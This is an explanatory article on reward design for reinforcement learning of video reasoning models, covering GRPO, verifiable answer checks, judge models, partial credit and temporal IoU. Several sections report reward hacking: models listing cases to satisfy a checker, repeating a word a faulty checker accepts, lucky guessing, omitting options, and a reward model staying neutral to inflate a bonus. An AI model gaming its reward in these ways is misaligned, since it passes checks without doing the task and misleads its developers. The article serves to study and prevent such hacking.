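# Designing Rewards for Video Reasoning Models: What Can Be Checked, Where Checking Fails, and How Models Exploit It

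## How a reward trains a video model

A video model is a language model that also takes video frames as input and answers in text. Given a cooking clip, it may name the ingredient added after the onions or give the second at which the pan catches fire. Since early 2025, developers have increasingly trained such models by reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to the same question, a program gives each response a score (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The program usually only compares the text of the response with a stored answer or a stored start and end time. How the program is written determines what the model learns, including behavior the developers didn't intend.

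### From video to tokens

The model receives a selection of still frames from the video. Some set-ups take frames at a fixed rate. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how video models locate events in time, takes two per second. Others set a maximum number of frames. *FrameGRPO* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) used at most 32 per training video, spread evenly over the clip. A four-minute clip yields 480 frames at two per second, but a 32-frame cap leaves one frame every seven and a half seconds.

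A vision encoder, a neural network for images, then turns each frame into a grid of vectors. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, a small network merges each 2×2 block of vectors into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The language model processes these tokens in one sequence with the words. Each token takes memory and time to process, so there is a trade-off between the number of frames and their resolution. *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (2026) ran the model Molmo2 with at most 384 frames of 81 tokens each, or 31,104 tokens in total. At that limit, an hour-long film gets only about one frame every nine seconds. *TimeLens* uses two frames per second but at lower resolution, with at most about 320×320 pixels per frame in a 110-second video.

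Video frames don't indicate when they occur, so Qwen3-VL puts a short text such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames. The previous version, Qwen2.5-VL, encoded time in the numbers that mark each token's position, but in long videos these numbers became so large and sparse that the model understood the videos less well. *TimeLens* also tried writing the time in red in the corner of every frame. A model that receives these times in its input can write times in its output, and a simple pattern-matching rule can extract the start and end times from a sentence such as "the event happens in 12.4 – 15.0 seconds".

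The model receives no information about what happens between two sampled frames, but sampling more frames does not always help. In one clip from Sun and colleagues, the model needs 32 frames to connect a girl's movement with her kite, because 16 frames miss the evidence. In another, 16 frames capture someone spreading a condiment, but with 32 frames a later event distracts the model.

The person who wrote the stored answer probably watched the moving clip, but the model receives only sampled frames, so the reward may depend on something the model was never shown. Suppose the cooking question offers salt, stock, garlic and wine, and the stored answer is garlic. If the cook adds the garlic between two sampled frames, the model can answer correctly only by guessing or by inferring from the surrounding frames, and the program rewards the answer either way.

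### From imitation to reward

The older way to teach a model a task is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies a finished response to every question, and training raises the probability of that response token by token. For reasoning tasks, the response includes written intermediate steps. The survey *Video-LMM Post-Training* (Tang, Bi et al., 2025) finds these steps too rigid because the model imitates a fixed sequence, gets no practice in recovering from errors, and generalises poorly to harder cases. SFT is now mostly used to teach the output format before reinforcement learning starts.

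Sun and colleagues compared the two on the same 8,000 questions. Their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 57.4% on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding. SFT lowered this to 53.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 60.0%. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because the team kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which are the ones reinforcement learning can learn from. SFT sometimes does better. It raised the older Qwen2-VL-7B's score on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, from 23.2% to 29.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 27.6%.

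Reinforcement learning needs a score for each new response the model generates. Until 2025, the standard source of this score was a learned preference model. People compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network learns a score $r$ such that the probability of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A response that scores one point higher therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The video model then trains to raise this score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which some video models use, skips the separate network and trains on the pairs directly. Both methods need preference data, and for video, a person or another model has to go through the clip for every comparison.

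*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open language models, named the alternative reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the training objective but replaces the preference model with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The first model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published two months later, skipped SFT and trained on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them is expensive.

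Video researchers adopted this approach within months, and most of the trained models in Tang and colleagues' table use it. Part of the appeal was that it needed less data. Video-RTS, one of the models in the table, used about 6,000 questions to match systems trained on some 165,000 SFT examples. But the switch was never complete. DeepSeek kept preference models for general conversation and used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them. Qwen3-VL's training combines rules with judge models, which are language models that score a response against a reference, because a rule tends to reject a correct answer in unusual wording.

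### GRPO, step by step

Nearly all of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. Older methods such as PPO train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforce responses that earn more than predicted. *Reinforced MLLM*, a survey by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), explains that GRPO drops the critic and compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

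For each question the model samples a group of $G$ complete responses, or rollouts. Typical values are 8, as in *VideoKR* (2026), and 16, as in *DeepSeek-R1*. The reward program gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$. With $m$ for the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ for their standard deviation, the advantage of that rollout is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Take four rollouts on the cooking question, of which the first and last answer "garlic". The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, each lies 0.5 away from it, and so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (This divides the summed squares by $G$, as He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, do. Code that divides by $G-1$ gives ±0.87.)

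| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.245 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 0.06, 0.02, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.0245 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |

Training then changes the model so that rollouts with positive advantage become more probable and those with negative advantage less so. If $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it, the quantity to maximise is

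$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The clipping limits each step. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a good rollout is 20% more probable than before, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *VideoKR* sets this term's weight $\beta$ to 0.01, and *DeepSeek-R1* sets it to 0.001.

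The advantage applies to the whole rollout, including the reasoning. If the first rollout mentions the garlic visible in one frame and the last reasons that garlic usually follows onions, both get +1, and training reinforces both habits equally.

Rewards can be graded when an answer can be partly right, such as a predicted time interval that overlaps the true one. Rewards of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0 distinguish among four rollouts that an all-or-nothing rule might have rejected. The rollout that scored 0.2 is better than two of the others, but its reward equals the group's mean, so it gets no push in either direction. The rewards in the last row of the table are ten times smaller, but the advantages are identical because dividing by the standard deviation removes the absolute scale. A group of poor rollouts therefore pushes the model as hard as a group with one excellent rollout if the rewards are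 in the same proportions. Some versions, including the one Tang and colleagues give, omit this division, so smaller rewards push less.

### Groups without signal

If all rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, whether the answers were all wrong or all right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and its $G$ rollouts are independent. The chance that they are all right or all wrong is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For $p = 0.1$, this is 43% with 8 rollouts and 19% with 16. For $p = 0.5$ and 8 rollouts, it is below 1%.

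He et al. measured this on mathematics problems with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that 28 to 45% of training batches had collapsed in this way, while the loss and accuracy curves looked normal. They propose logging the share of groups whose rewards have almost no spread, which adds almost no computation because GRPO already calculates the spread. Over 245 training runs, the early value of this share accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Those runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both quantities, so the result supports monitoring the share more strongly than it supports a causal effect of that size.

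A group can also produce no advantages for a reason specific to video. All its rollouts normally receive the same frames, and Sun and colleagues point out that they can all fail if those frames lack the decisive moment. On multiple-choice questions, guessing hides part of the problem, because eight independent guesses among four options include at least one correct answer in 90% of groups. Those groups do produce advantages, but they reward luck. Sun and colleagues gave some rollouts in each group fewer frames than the rest, which raised the Video-MME score from 60.0% to 60.7%. They then added extra credit for correct answers from fewer frames, given only when every rollout with the full set had failed. This brought the score to 61.3%, a modest total gain of 1.3 points.

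The more common remedy is to filter the questions beforehand. Sun's team sampled eight responses per question, dropped questions with no correct responses or only correct ones, and kept 8,000 examples from a pool of about 116,000. Qwen3-VL's developers sampled 16 responses per question, discarded multimodal questions that the model always failed, and removed those it got right more than 90% of the time. Filtering doesn't reveal why the model always fails a question, which may be because the question is hard, the frames miss the event, or the stored answer is wrong. Filtering also doesn't help a model whose rollouts have become too similar. *TimeLens* reports no improvement from reinforcement learning on Qwen3-VL, and suggests this is probably because the model had already had so much training of this kind that its attempts hardly varied.

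### What "verifiable" can hide

A verifiable reward is a score that a fixed rule computes by comparing a response with stored ground truth. The name suggests three separate things that this definition does not guarantee: that the rule is exact, that the stored ground truth is correct, and that passing the check means doing the task.

Inexact rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A program that checks for the letter C may reject "garlic", even when that is the text of option C. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewritings of an answer. Rules can also misread times. Qwen3-VL learned timestamps both in seconds and in hours, minutes and seconds, and a rule that takes the first two numbers from "1:05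 to 1:12" reads the interval as second 1 to second 5. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the checker before training, which means running it on many odd inputs to find the ones it misjudges.

When a label is wrong, an exact rule always rewards answers that match it. Gupta and Joshi report that 62% of a sample of database-query tasks had annotation errors. In the same work, replacing correct labels with the model's own typical mistakes lowered average accuracy on mathematics tests by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

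A model can exploit a reward even when the rule is exact and every label is correct. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines puzzles in which a model should find a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the model's output assigned the right direction to each given train. Models trained with verifiable rewards stopped looking for a rule and listed each train with its direction, which the checker accepted. When the researchers also required the output to hold in a logically equivalent version of the puzzle, training no longer produced this shortcut. The rollout that reached "garlic" from general knowledge of recipes is the analogous case for video. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to checking only the final answer, which does not show how the model reached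 it.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the model exploits this last gap to raise its reward without doing the intended task better. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that, across all possible randomised behaviours, two rewards can satisfy this only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is too strict to be useful, since practically every reward fails it, and proposes counting behaviour as hacking only when true performance falls below some threshold. The theorem gives reward designers a reason to stop looking for an unhackable reward and to ask how far a particular reward can mislead.

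Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, split accepted responses into correct ones and accepted errors, which shows how reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of responses at first and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are correct. Later it accepts 70%, and half of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 20 points, but correctness has fallen by 10, to 35%.

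Defects in the reward rule lead to hacking when the model can trigger them at will. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi discuss, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of its questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. The errors were random, so the model could not learn to exploit them. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", which is easy for a model to repeat. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker.

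Qwen3-VL learned to inspect images with tools. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for coherent reasoning over the tool's output, both scored by judge models. In early experiments the model defaulted to a single tool call for every question, however difficult, so its developers added a third reward that compares the number of calls with a target estimated in advance.

### The designer's decisions, in order

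The designer first decides what to check. For the cooking clip, this could be the option letter, a free-text answer, the interval in which the garlic goes in, or several of these. This choice determines which behaviours the program cannot tell apart. The designer then chooses how to score the output. Exact match gives 0 or 1, while text similarity or temporal IoU (the overlap of the predicted and true intervals divided by their union) gives a graded value, which leaves fewer groups without signal. The designer also needs ground truth, and has to find out how often it is wrong and whether the sampled frames contain the evidence for it.

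An answer check alone rewards a lucky guess as much as a correct answer based on careful observation, so the designer may add a reward for evidence, such as citing the right moment. The designer must then combine these rewards into one number, and GRPO's normalisation can give a component with a small weight a large effect. *VideoKR* weights accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1, but on questions the model cannot answer, it learns only from format. In a group of four wrong answers, three of them properly formatted, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73.

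The last step is testing, which has to use information that the reward never used. Moya and colleagues prove that, for a checker that accepts every correct response, the complete training record has the same statistical distribution whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong, so more logging cannot reveal the errors. Someone has to sample the rewarded responses and check independently whether they are right. Gupta and Joshi advise doing this at the end of training as well as at the start, because the responses the checker judges change as the model learns.

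## Rewarding the final answer

The final answer is the easiest part of a response to check, and most video systems start there. A program finds the answer, usually between two tags requested in the prompt, and applies a rule that suits the type of answer. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses exact match for option letters and numbers, one minus the relative error for continuous quantities, word error rate for text in the picture, and word overlap for free-form answers. Most of its training questions have a letter or a number as the answer, because simple rules score those reliably. *VideoRFT* (2025) uses almost the same rules.

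Captions and object locations need other signals, and some systems use a second model to do the scoring.

| Signal | What it needs | What it costs | How it is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, option letter | Plausible wrong options | Almost nothing | Guessing, or clues in the options |
| Exact match, number | One agreed value | Almost nothing | Giving the most common value |
| Tolerance, number | A scale for the error | Almost nothing | Always giving a middling value |
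| Word overlap | A short stored answer | Almost nothing | Likely wording around a wrong key word |
| Judge model | A stored answer and a tested prompt | One model call per rollout | Wording that the judge overrates |
| Event recall, captions | A list of events for each video | One or more model calls per caption | Listing every plausible event |
| Box overlap | Boxes, often in many frames | Little computing, much annotation | Oversized or stationary boxes |
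| Format check | A text pattern | Almost nothing | A correct template with a poor answer |
| Learned reward model | Thousands of human preferences | Training a model, then one call per rollout | Outputs unlike its training data |

### Numbers and free text

Exact match suits small counts. A graded score gives credit for near misses, but it also rewards a model for always giving the same middle value. Suppose the true count is equally often 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A model that always answers 3 is right 20% of the time. If the graded score is one minus the relative error, with negative values set to 0, that model earns 0, 0.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.6, or 0.57 on average. A graded score works better for distances or durations, where almost no response matches the stored value exactly and an exact rule would leave most groups without signal.

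For free text, Feng's team averages three ROUGE scores, which measure how much wording the response shares with the stored answer. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Each is an F1 score, so it falls both when the response has extra words and when it lacks words from the stored answer. *EVA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same average to train a video agent, a model that chooses which frames to look at.

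If the stored answer is "she adds the chopped garlic after the onions", a response with "ginger" in place of "garlic" is wrong but shares seven of eight words and five of seven word pairs, and its average score is 0.82. The one-word response "garlic" is correct but scores 0.15. Storing short answers fixes this, because "ginger" scores 0 when the stored answer is just "garlic". Zhang's team accordingly had the model that wrote their training questions keep the answers concise.

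Scoring answers by word overlap can also weaken other parts of a reward. *VideoRFT* adds a bonus for reasoning that agrees with the visual input, but only if the accuracy reward is above zero, so that plausible reasoning towards a wrong answer earns no bonus. This condition works for multiple choice, but with ROUGE a single shared "the" lifts the score above zero, so it excludes hardly any wrong answers. A threshold such as 0.5 would be safer.

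### What a guess earns

If a model guesses in all eight rollouts on a four-option question, two will be correct on average. When exactly two are correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58, the same as if two rollouts had found the evidence and six had missed it.

Most models know some answers and guess the rest. If a model knows a share $q$ of the answers and guesses evenly among $N$ options otherwise, its accuracy is $q + (1-q)/N$, and the lucky share of its correct rollouts is

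$$\frac{(1-q)/N}{q + (1-q)/N} = \frac{1-q}{1+(N-1)q}$$

With $q = 0.4$ and four options, accuracy is 55%, and 27% of the correct rollouts are lucky. Training still reinforces the reasoning in those lucky rollouts. The lucky share is 69% for a model that knows 10% of the answers and 6% for one that knows 80%, so guessing does the most damage on hard questions and early in training. The lucky share also rises if the model can rule out wrong options, from 27% to 43% when it eliminates two of the four.

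For GRPO, even these figures can be too low. If "knows 40%" means that the model always answers 40% of the questions correctly, all eight rollouts on each of those questions get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. All the learning then comes from the other 60%, where every correct rollout is a guess. The usual filter, which drops questions that the model always or never gets right, makes this worse because it removes the known questions and keeps about nine in ten of the guessed ones. The 27% applies if the model finds the evidence in 40% of its rollouts on each question. Real training sets probably lie between these two cases.

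Guessing weakens the reward signal but doesn't reverse it. Suppose one method of watching the video finds the answer 60% of the time and another finds it 20% of the time, and both guess among four options when they don't find it. They score 70% and 40%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30. Training still favours the better method on average, but with more noise. When the sampled frames miss the event, though, no method does better than chance, so the reward is only noise.

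A model is less likely to guess correctly when there are more possible answers. In *VR-Thinker*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to judge which of two generated videos is better. With three possible verdicts (first, second or tie) and 70% accuracy, they estimate that 15% of all rollouts are right by luck. They then require verdicts on three separate qualities as well as the overall one, which gives 81 combinations and reduces the estimate to 0.375%. That figure assumes that accuracy stays at 70% on the harder task and that only a fully correct answer counts. Their actual reward gives half its weight to the overall verdict and half to the average of the other three. Full marks by luck therefore become rarer, but a random guess still earns a third of the maximum on average, as it did before.

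### Multiple choice or open answers

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study using still images, found that answer options can also leak clues that a model can exploit. In one example, a model eliminates the wrong options for bad reasons, picks the right letter and gets the reward. Liu and colleagues argue that training then amplifies this habit. They rewrote 20,000 multiple-choice questions as open ones and trained Qwen2.5-VL on them with GRPO. Compared with training on the original questions, this raised accuracy on open questions by about six points without lowering accuracy on multiple-choice tests. They also found that models score up to 20 points higher on multiple-choice questions than on the open versions. Guessing without any clues would explain much of such a gap, since a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 55% on four-option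 questions.

*OmniReasoner* (2026), a system for long videos with sound, keeps multiple choice and tries to remove clues that give away the answer. Its question-writing model is instructed to make the options grammatically alike and within 10 to 15% of each other in length. A second language model then tries to answer without the video, and the developers discard questions that it solves with high confidence. This filter takes little work and is worth copying, but it tests one question at a time. A model in training sees thousands of questions from the same writer and can learn patterns that no single question reveals. One such pattern may come from the instructions themselves, which require that the correct option be neither the longest nor the shortest. With four options, a model that learned this rule could discard two and guess right half the time.

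Open-ended questions have no options to choose from, so guessing rarely works, but grading them means deciding whether "a clove of garlic" matches "garlic". Word overlap is a poor test of this, and a judge model replaces the exact check with another model's output. A good compromise is an open-ended question whose answer is a number, a name or a single word, because the answer is hard to guess and a rule can still check it. Liu and colleagues follow this approach. They sort questions by answer type, then rewrite and check each type differently to keep as many questions as possible verifiable.

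Zhang and colleagues trained their agent on a mix of about 9,600 open questions and 1,100 multiple-choice ones because it was still raising its reward with plausible guesses that the frames did not support. The agent did better on Video-MME with this mix than with either format alone. The open questions presumably made guessing ineffective, while the multiple-choice questions provided exact scores and practice in the test's format.

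*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) does the opposite, converting open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. It gives a text model two responses to a task and asks which is better, so that a rule can check the letter it chooses. But a random guess is right half the time, and the reward trains the model to compare responses rather than write them.

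### Partial credit

Some questions have several correct options. Dang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Video Reasoning with Focused Thinking*, use them to get graded rewards from multiple choice. Since such questions are scarce, they also produce them by negation. "Why did the boy pick up one present?" becomes "Why didn't the boy…", so the formerly wrong options become right. They delete some correct options at random so that the model doesn't learn that a negated question always has many answers. If $P$ is the set of options the model picks and $C$ the correct set, the reward is

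$$R = \begin{cases} |P|/|C| & \text{if every option in } P \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If B and D are correct, picking only B earns 0.5, and picking B and C earns 0.

This rule encourages the model to leave options out. Suppose it has selected $k$ options that are certain to be correct. Adding a wrong option would reduce the reward to zero, so adding another option raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct exceeds $k/(k+1)$, which is 50% for the second option and 67% for the third. Partial credit also makes guessing as rewarding as it is on an ordinary four-option question. One random letter earns 0.25 on average, however many options are correct, whereas without partial credit a random choice among the 15 non-empty subsets of four options is right only 7% of the time.

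Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 questions from CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects. They tested partial credit with and without token weighting, which gives more influence to the positions in a response where the rollouts differ most.

| Training | Reward | CLEVRER, all questions | CLEVRER, several correct options | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | All or nothing | 41.1% | 32.3% | 65.1% |
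| GRPO | Partial credit | 41.2% | 28.1% | 64.6% |
| With token weighting | All or nothing | 42.6% | 26.0% | 65.0% |
| With token weighting | Partial credit | 50.4% | 42.5% | 65.8% |

All scores count an answer as correct only if it selects exactly the correct options. Partial credit raised accuracy substantially when combined with token weighting, but not without it. In plain GRPO, it lowered accuracy on questions with several correct options, which would be expected if the model learned to leave options out. The paper's claim that partial credit consistently helps is true for its own partial-credit score but not for exact accuracy. The type of question mattered more. Under plain GRPO with the all-or-nothing rule, replacing single-answer training questions with multiple-answer ones raised CLEVRER accuracy from 32.6% to 41.1%, but the same change made almost no difference with questions from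 another dataset, STAR (29.3% against 29.1%).

Partial credit also doesn't guarantee that training will make a response more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a group with rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The half-right response has an advantage of −0.30, so training makes it less likely.

### Judge models

A judge model's input limits what it can detect. *VideoBrain* (2026), a system that learns which frames to sample, uses two language models to compare its answers with the stored ones. One scores multiple-choice answers 0 or 1, and the other scores open answers from 0 to 1 by similarity. A judge that receives only the model's answer and the stored one is fast, but every error in the stored answer carries over into its scoring, and it can't tell whether the model used the video.

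Zhang and colleagues instead use a judge to guard against lucky guesses. When their agent answers a multiple-choice question, a copy of the base model receives the question and the last frames that the agent retrieved. The agent gets the reward only if both choose the correct option. With four options and independent guesses, guessing earns the reward one time in 16 instead of one in four. The guesses are unlikely to be fully independent, because the agent started from the same base model and may share its biases. The check also doesn't catch questions that both can answer from the wording alone. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's Video-MME score from 56.5% to about 60%, but that stage combined the judge with open questions and new training data, so the gain can't be credited to the judge.

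*AffToM* (2026), which covers questions about what people in a scene think and feel, scores the answer letter by exact match and adds a judge to assess whether the reasoning supports the answer. The judge is given frames and subtitles but not the stored answer, so it can't approve reasoning just because it ends in the right letter.

A judge is slower than a rule. A training step on 64 questions with eight rollouts each needs 512 scores, and every judge call that includes frames has to process them again. Graded scores can also reward meaningless differences. If a judge gives four equally good answers 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so training favors the first answer for no good reason. A scale with two or three levels, tested against human ratings, reduces this risk.

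### Captions and boxes

A caption has no single correct wording, so designers usually score its content. One reward for video models that Tang and colleagues list is event recall, the share of events on a stored list that the caption mentions. Usually a judge model decides whether each event is present. Recall alone favours long captions that mention everything likely to happen. With five events on the list, a caption that names four of them and invents six others has a recall of 0.8, while a caption that names three and invents none has 0.6. An F1 score, which also counts the inventions, gives the first caption 0.53 and the second 0.75. But F1 requires a complete list, because it counts true events missing from the list as inventions.

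A finer approach compares facts one by one. *Reinforcing Consistency in Video MLLMs with Structured Rewards* (2026) combines three rewards. One is based on a scene graph, which lists objects and the relations between them, and another is based on time. Removing the temporal reward lowered the results the least.

For questions about where an object is, the reward is the area shared by the predicted and stored boxes divided by the area they cover together. A horizontal error of 10 pixels gives 0.82 for a box 100 pixels wide but only 0.33 for one 20 pixels wide, so the same error lowers the reward more for small objects. Boxes that don't touch get 0 however close they are, so some systems add a term for the distance between the centres, according to Tang and colleagues. If the object fills 40% of the picture, a box around the whole picture gets 0.4 without locating anything. When the overlap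 is averaged over many frames, a stationary box also scores well if the object barely moves.

### Format rewards

A format reward is a fixed amount given to a response in the required layout, typically reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The layout lets the program find the answer. When the base model already writes in that layout, it has little to learn from the reward. *STVG-R1* (2026), which trains a model to locate objects in video, found nearly identical training curves with and without the format reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that format rewards can lead a model to exploit the answer template, and advises that the answer reward should usually dominate.

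The size of the reward for tool use matters. Zhang and colleagues give 0.05 to a rollout that uses the frame-selection tool but answers wrongly. They set this well below the 0.20 to 0.25 that random guessing earns on average, so that using the tool without trying to answer never earns more than trying. This safeguard works in groups with at least one correct answer. If every answer is wrong, the 0.05 alone determines the advantages, as the 0.1 did in *VideoKR*.

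Layout rules can also let a model admit that it doesn't know the answer. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) asks for a quick first answer, then reasoning, then a second answer, and allows a set phrase in place of the first answer when the question needs more thought. Under a plain 0-or-1 rule, the phrase and a wrong guess both score 0 for the first answer, but a guess among four options has a 25% chance of scoring 1. The model therefore has no reason to use the phrase, which the paper describes as an honest signal of difficulty. To encourage its use, a designer has to reward the phrase more than a guess scores on average.

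Some rewards also depend on the response's length. Feng and colleagues add 0.2 to a correct answer if the response is between 320 and 512 tokens long, to encourage thought without rambling. When all rollouts in a group are correct, their rewards differ only by this length bonus, so a padded response can earn a higher reward than a concise one.

### Learned video reward models

When there is no stored answer, designers can return to a preference model learned from human comparisons. Its training minimises $-\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ is the model's score for the preferred output and $r^-$ its score for the other. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred output scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. For video, most of this work is about judging which of two generated clips matches its prompt better,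 looks better or moves more naturally. A model trained to compare clips this way has not learned to check answers to questions about a video.

VR-Thinker, from Wang and colleagues, is one of the stronger examples. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. To compare two videos, it receives four frames from each and can request more. It first learned to imitate 1,200 worked examples from GPT-4o, then trained on its own responses in which every verdict was right, and finally trained with GRPO on human preference data, the largest set of which has 182,000 examples. On three preference tests, it agreed with the human choice in 76 to 82% of pairs when ties were excluded and 67 to 72% when they were included. VideoReward, an earlier model that outputs only a score, agreed in 63 to 74% of pairs without ties and 50 to 61% with them.

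VR-Thinker's own training included a bonus for verdicts that improved as the model looked at more frames. Raising the weight of this bonus above 0.2 did not help, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model exploited it by staying neutral at first so that its later improvement would be larger.

An accuracy of 80% on such tests is weak evidence of how well the model would work as a reward. Random guessing gets 50% when there are no ties, and at 80% one verdict in five is still wrong. Many test pairs come from different video generators, whereas GRPO compares rollouts of a single model on a single prompt, which tend to be more alike and harder to rank. Pair accuracy also doesn't measure the scores themselves, so *RewardVerse* (2026) measures how far a reward model's scores lie above human ones on average and how widely they spread. A constant excess doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the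 group's mean. But if scores barely differ between good and bad outputs, the differences that GRPO rescales are only noise.

The larger problem is that training changes the videos the reward model has to judge. Suppose it always prefers exaggerated camera movement, which people dislike, and this preference decides 5% of the test pairs. If it gets 84% of the other pairs right, its test accuracy is 80%. Training a video generator against this reward makes exaggerated movement more common. Once that movement decides half the pairs, accuracy falls to 42%, below chance, while the reward keeps rising. Wang and colleagues tested VR-Thinker on fixed preference data and did not use it to train a video generator. Before relying on such a model, a designer should briefly train a generator against it, collect human preferences on pairs of the new outputs, and measure the reward model's accuracy on them.

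## Rewarding the right moment in a video

A reward for the final answer doesn't check whether the model can tell when something happens. *VideoTemp-o3* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several video models could find described events in ActivityNet, a collection of videos of human activities. Video-R1, which was trained with answer rewards of the kind described above, scored 18.3%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, scored 26.8%. Video-R1 was also trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the answer rewards may account for only part of the drop. Developers who want a model to find moments usually reward that directly.

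Finding the right moment in a video, called temporal grounding, suits a fixed rule because the answer is just a start time and an end time. Suppose a cooking video lasts 400 seconds and the cook adds the garlic between seconds 40 and 50. SFT would train the model to reproduce the characters "40" and "50", with little regard for how far off a wrong number is. *Time-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "1.9 to 3.9" when the true interval is 2 to 4 seconds. The prediction is almost perfect, but SFT still penalises it heavily. A reward can instead measure how well the predicted interval overlaps the true one.

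### Temporal IoU

The standard measure is temporal IoU (tIoU), short for intersection over union. It divides the time that the predicted interval $P$ and the true interval $T$ share by the time that they cover together:

$$\text{tIoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

For the garlic, four predictions score as follows.

| Prediction | Time shared | Time covered together | tIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
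| 38 to 48 s | 8 s | 12 s | 0.67 |
| 0 to 100 s | 10 s | 100 s | 0.10 |
| 52 to 62 s | 0 s | 20 s | 0 |
| 300 to 310 s | 0 s | 20 s | 0 |

The same measure is also the usual test score. The metric mIoU is its average over a test set, and R1@0.7 is the share of queries on which the model's prediction scores at least 0.7.

The same timing error lowers the score more for a short event than for a long one, just as the same error in a box matters more for a small object. If the prediction has the right length but starts two seconds early, tIoU is 0.94 for a 60-second event, 0.67 for the garlic event and 0 for a two-second event. Inaccurate labels therefore distort the reward most for short events.

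### When every prediction misses

A prediction of 52 to 62 seconds starts two seconds after the garlic is in the pan, and one of 300 to 310 seconds is more than four minutes late, but both score 0 because tIoU gives partial credit only when the predicted and true intervals overlap. If all eight rollouts in a group miss, the group gives no training signal, even if one of them was nearly right.

In *TimeLens2*, a follow-up to *TimeLens*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. Over 300 training steps, all the tIoU rewards were equal in 13.8% of groups. They had deliberately favoured examples on which the model did badly, which produces more such groups. But the model still often missed after training with tIoU. On seven test sets with about 16,200 queries in total, 4,332 of its predictions didn't overlap the true interval at all.

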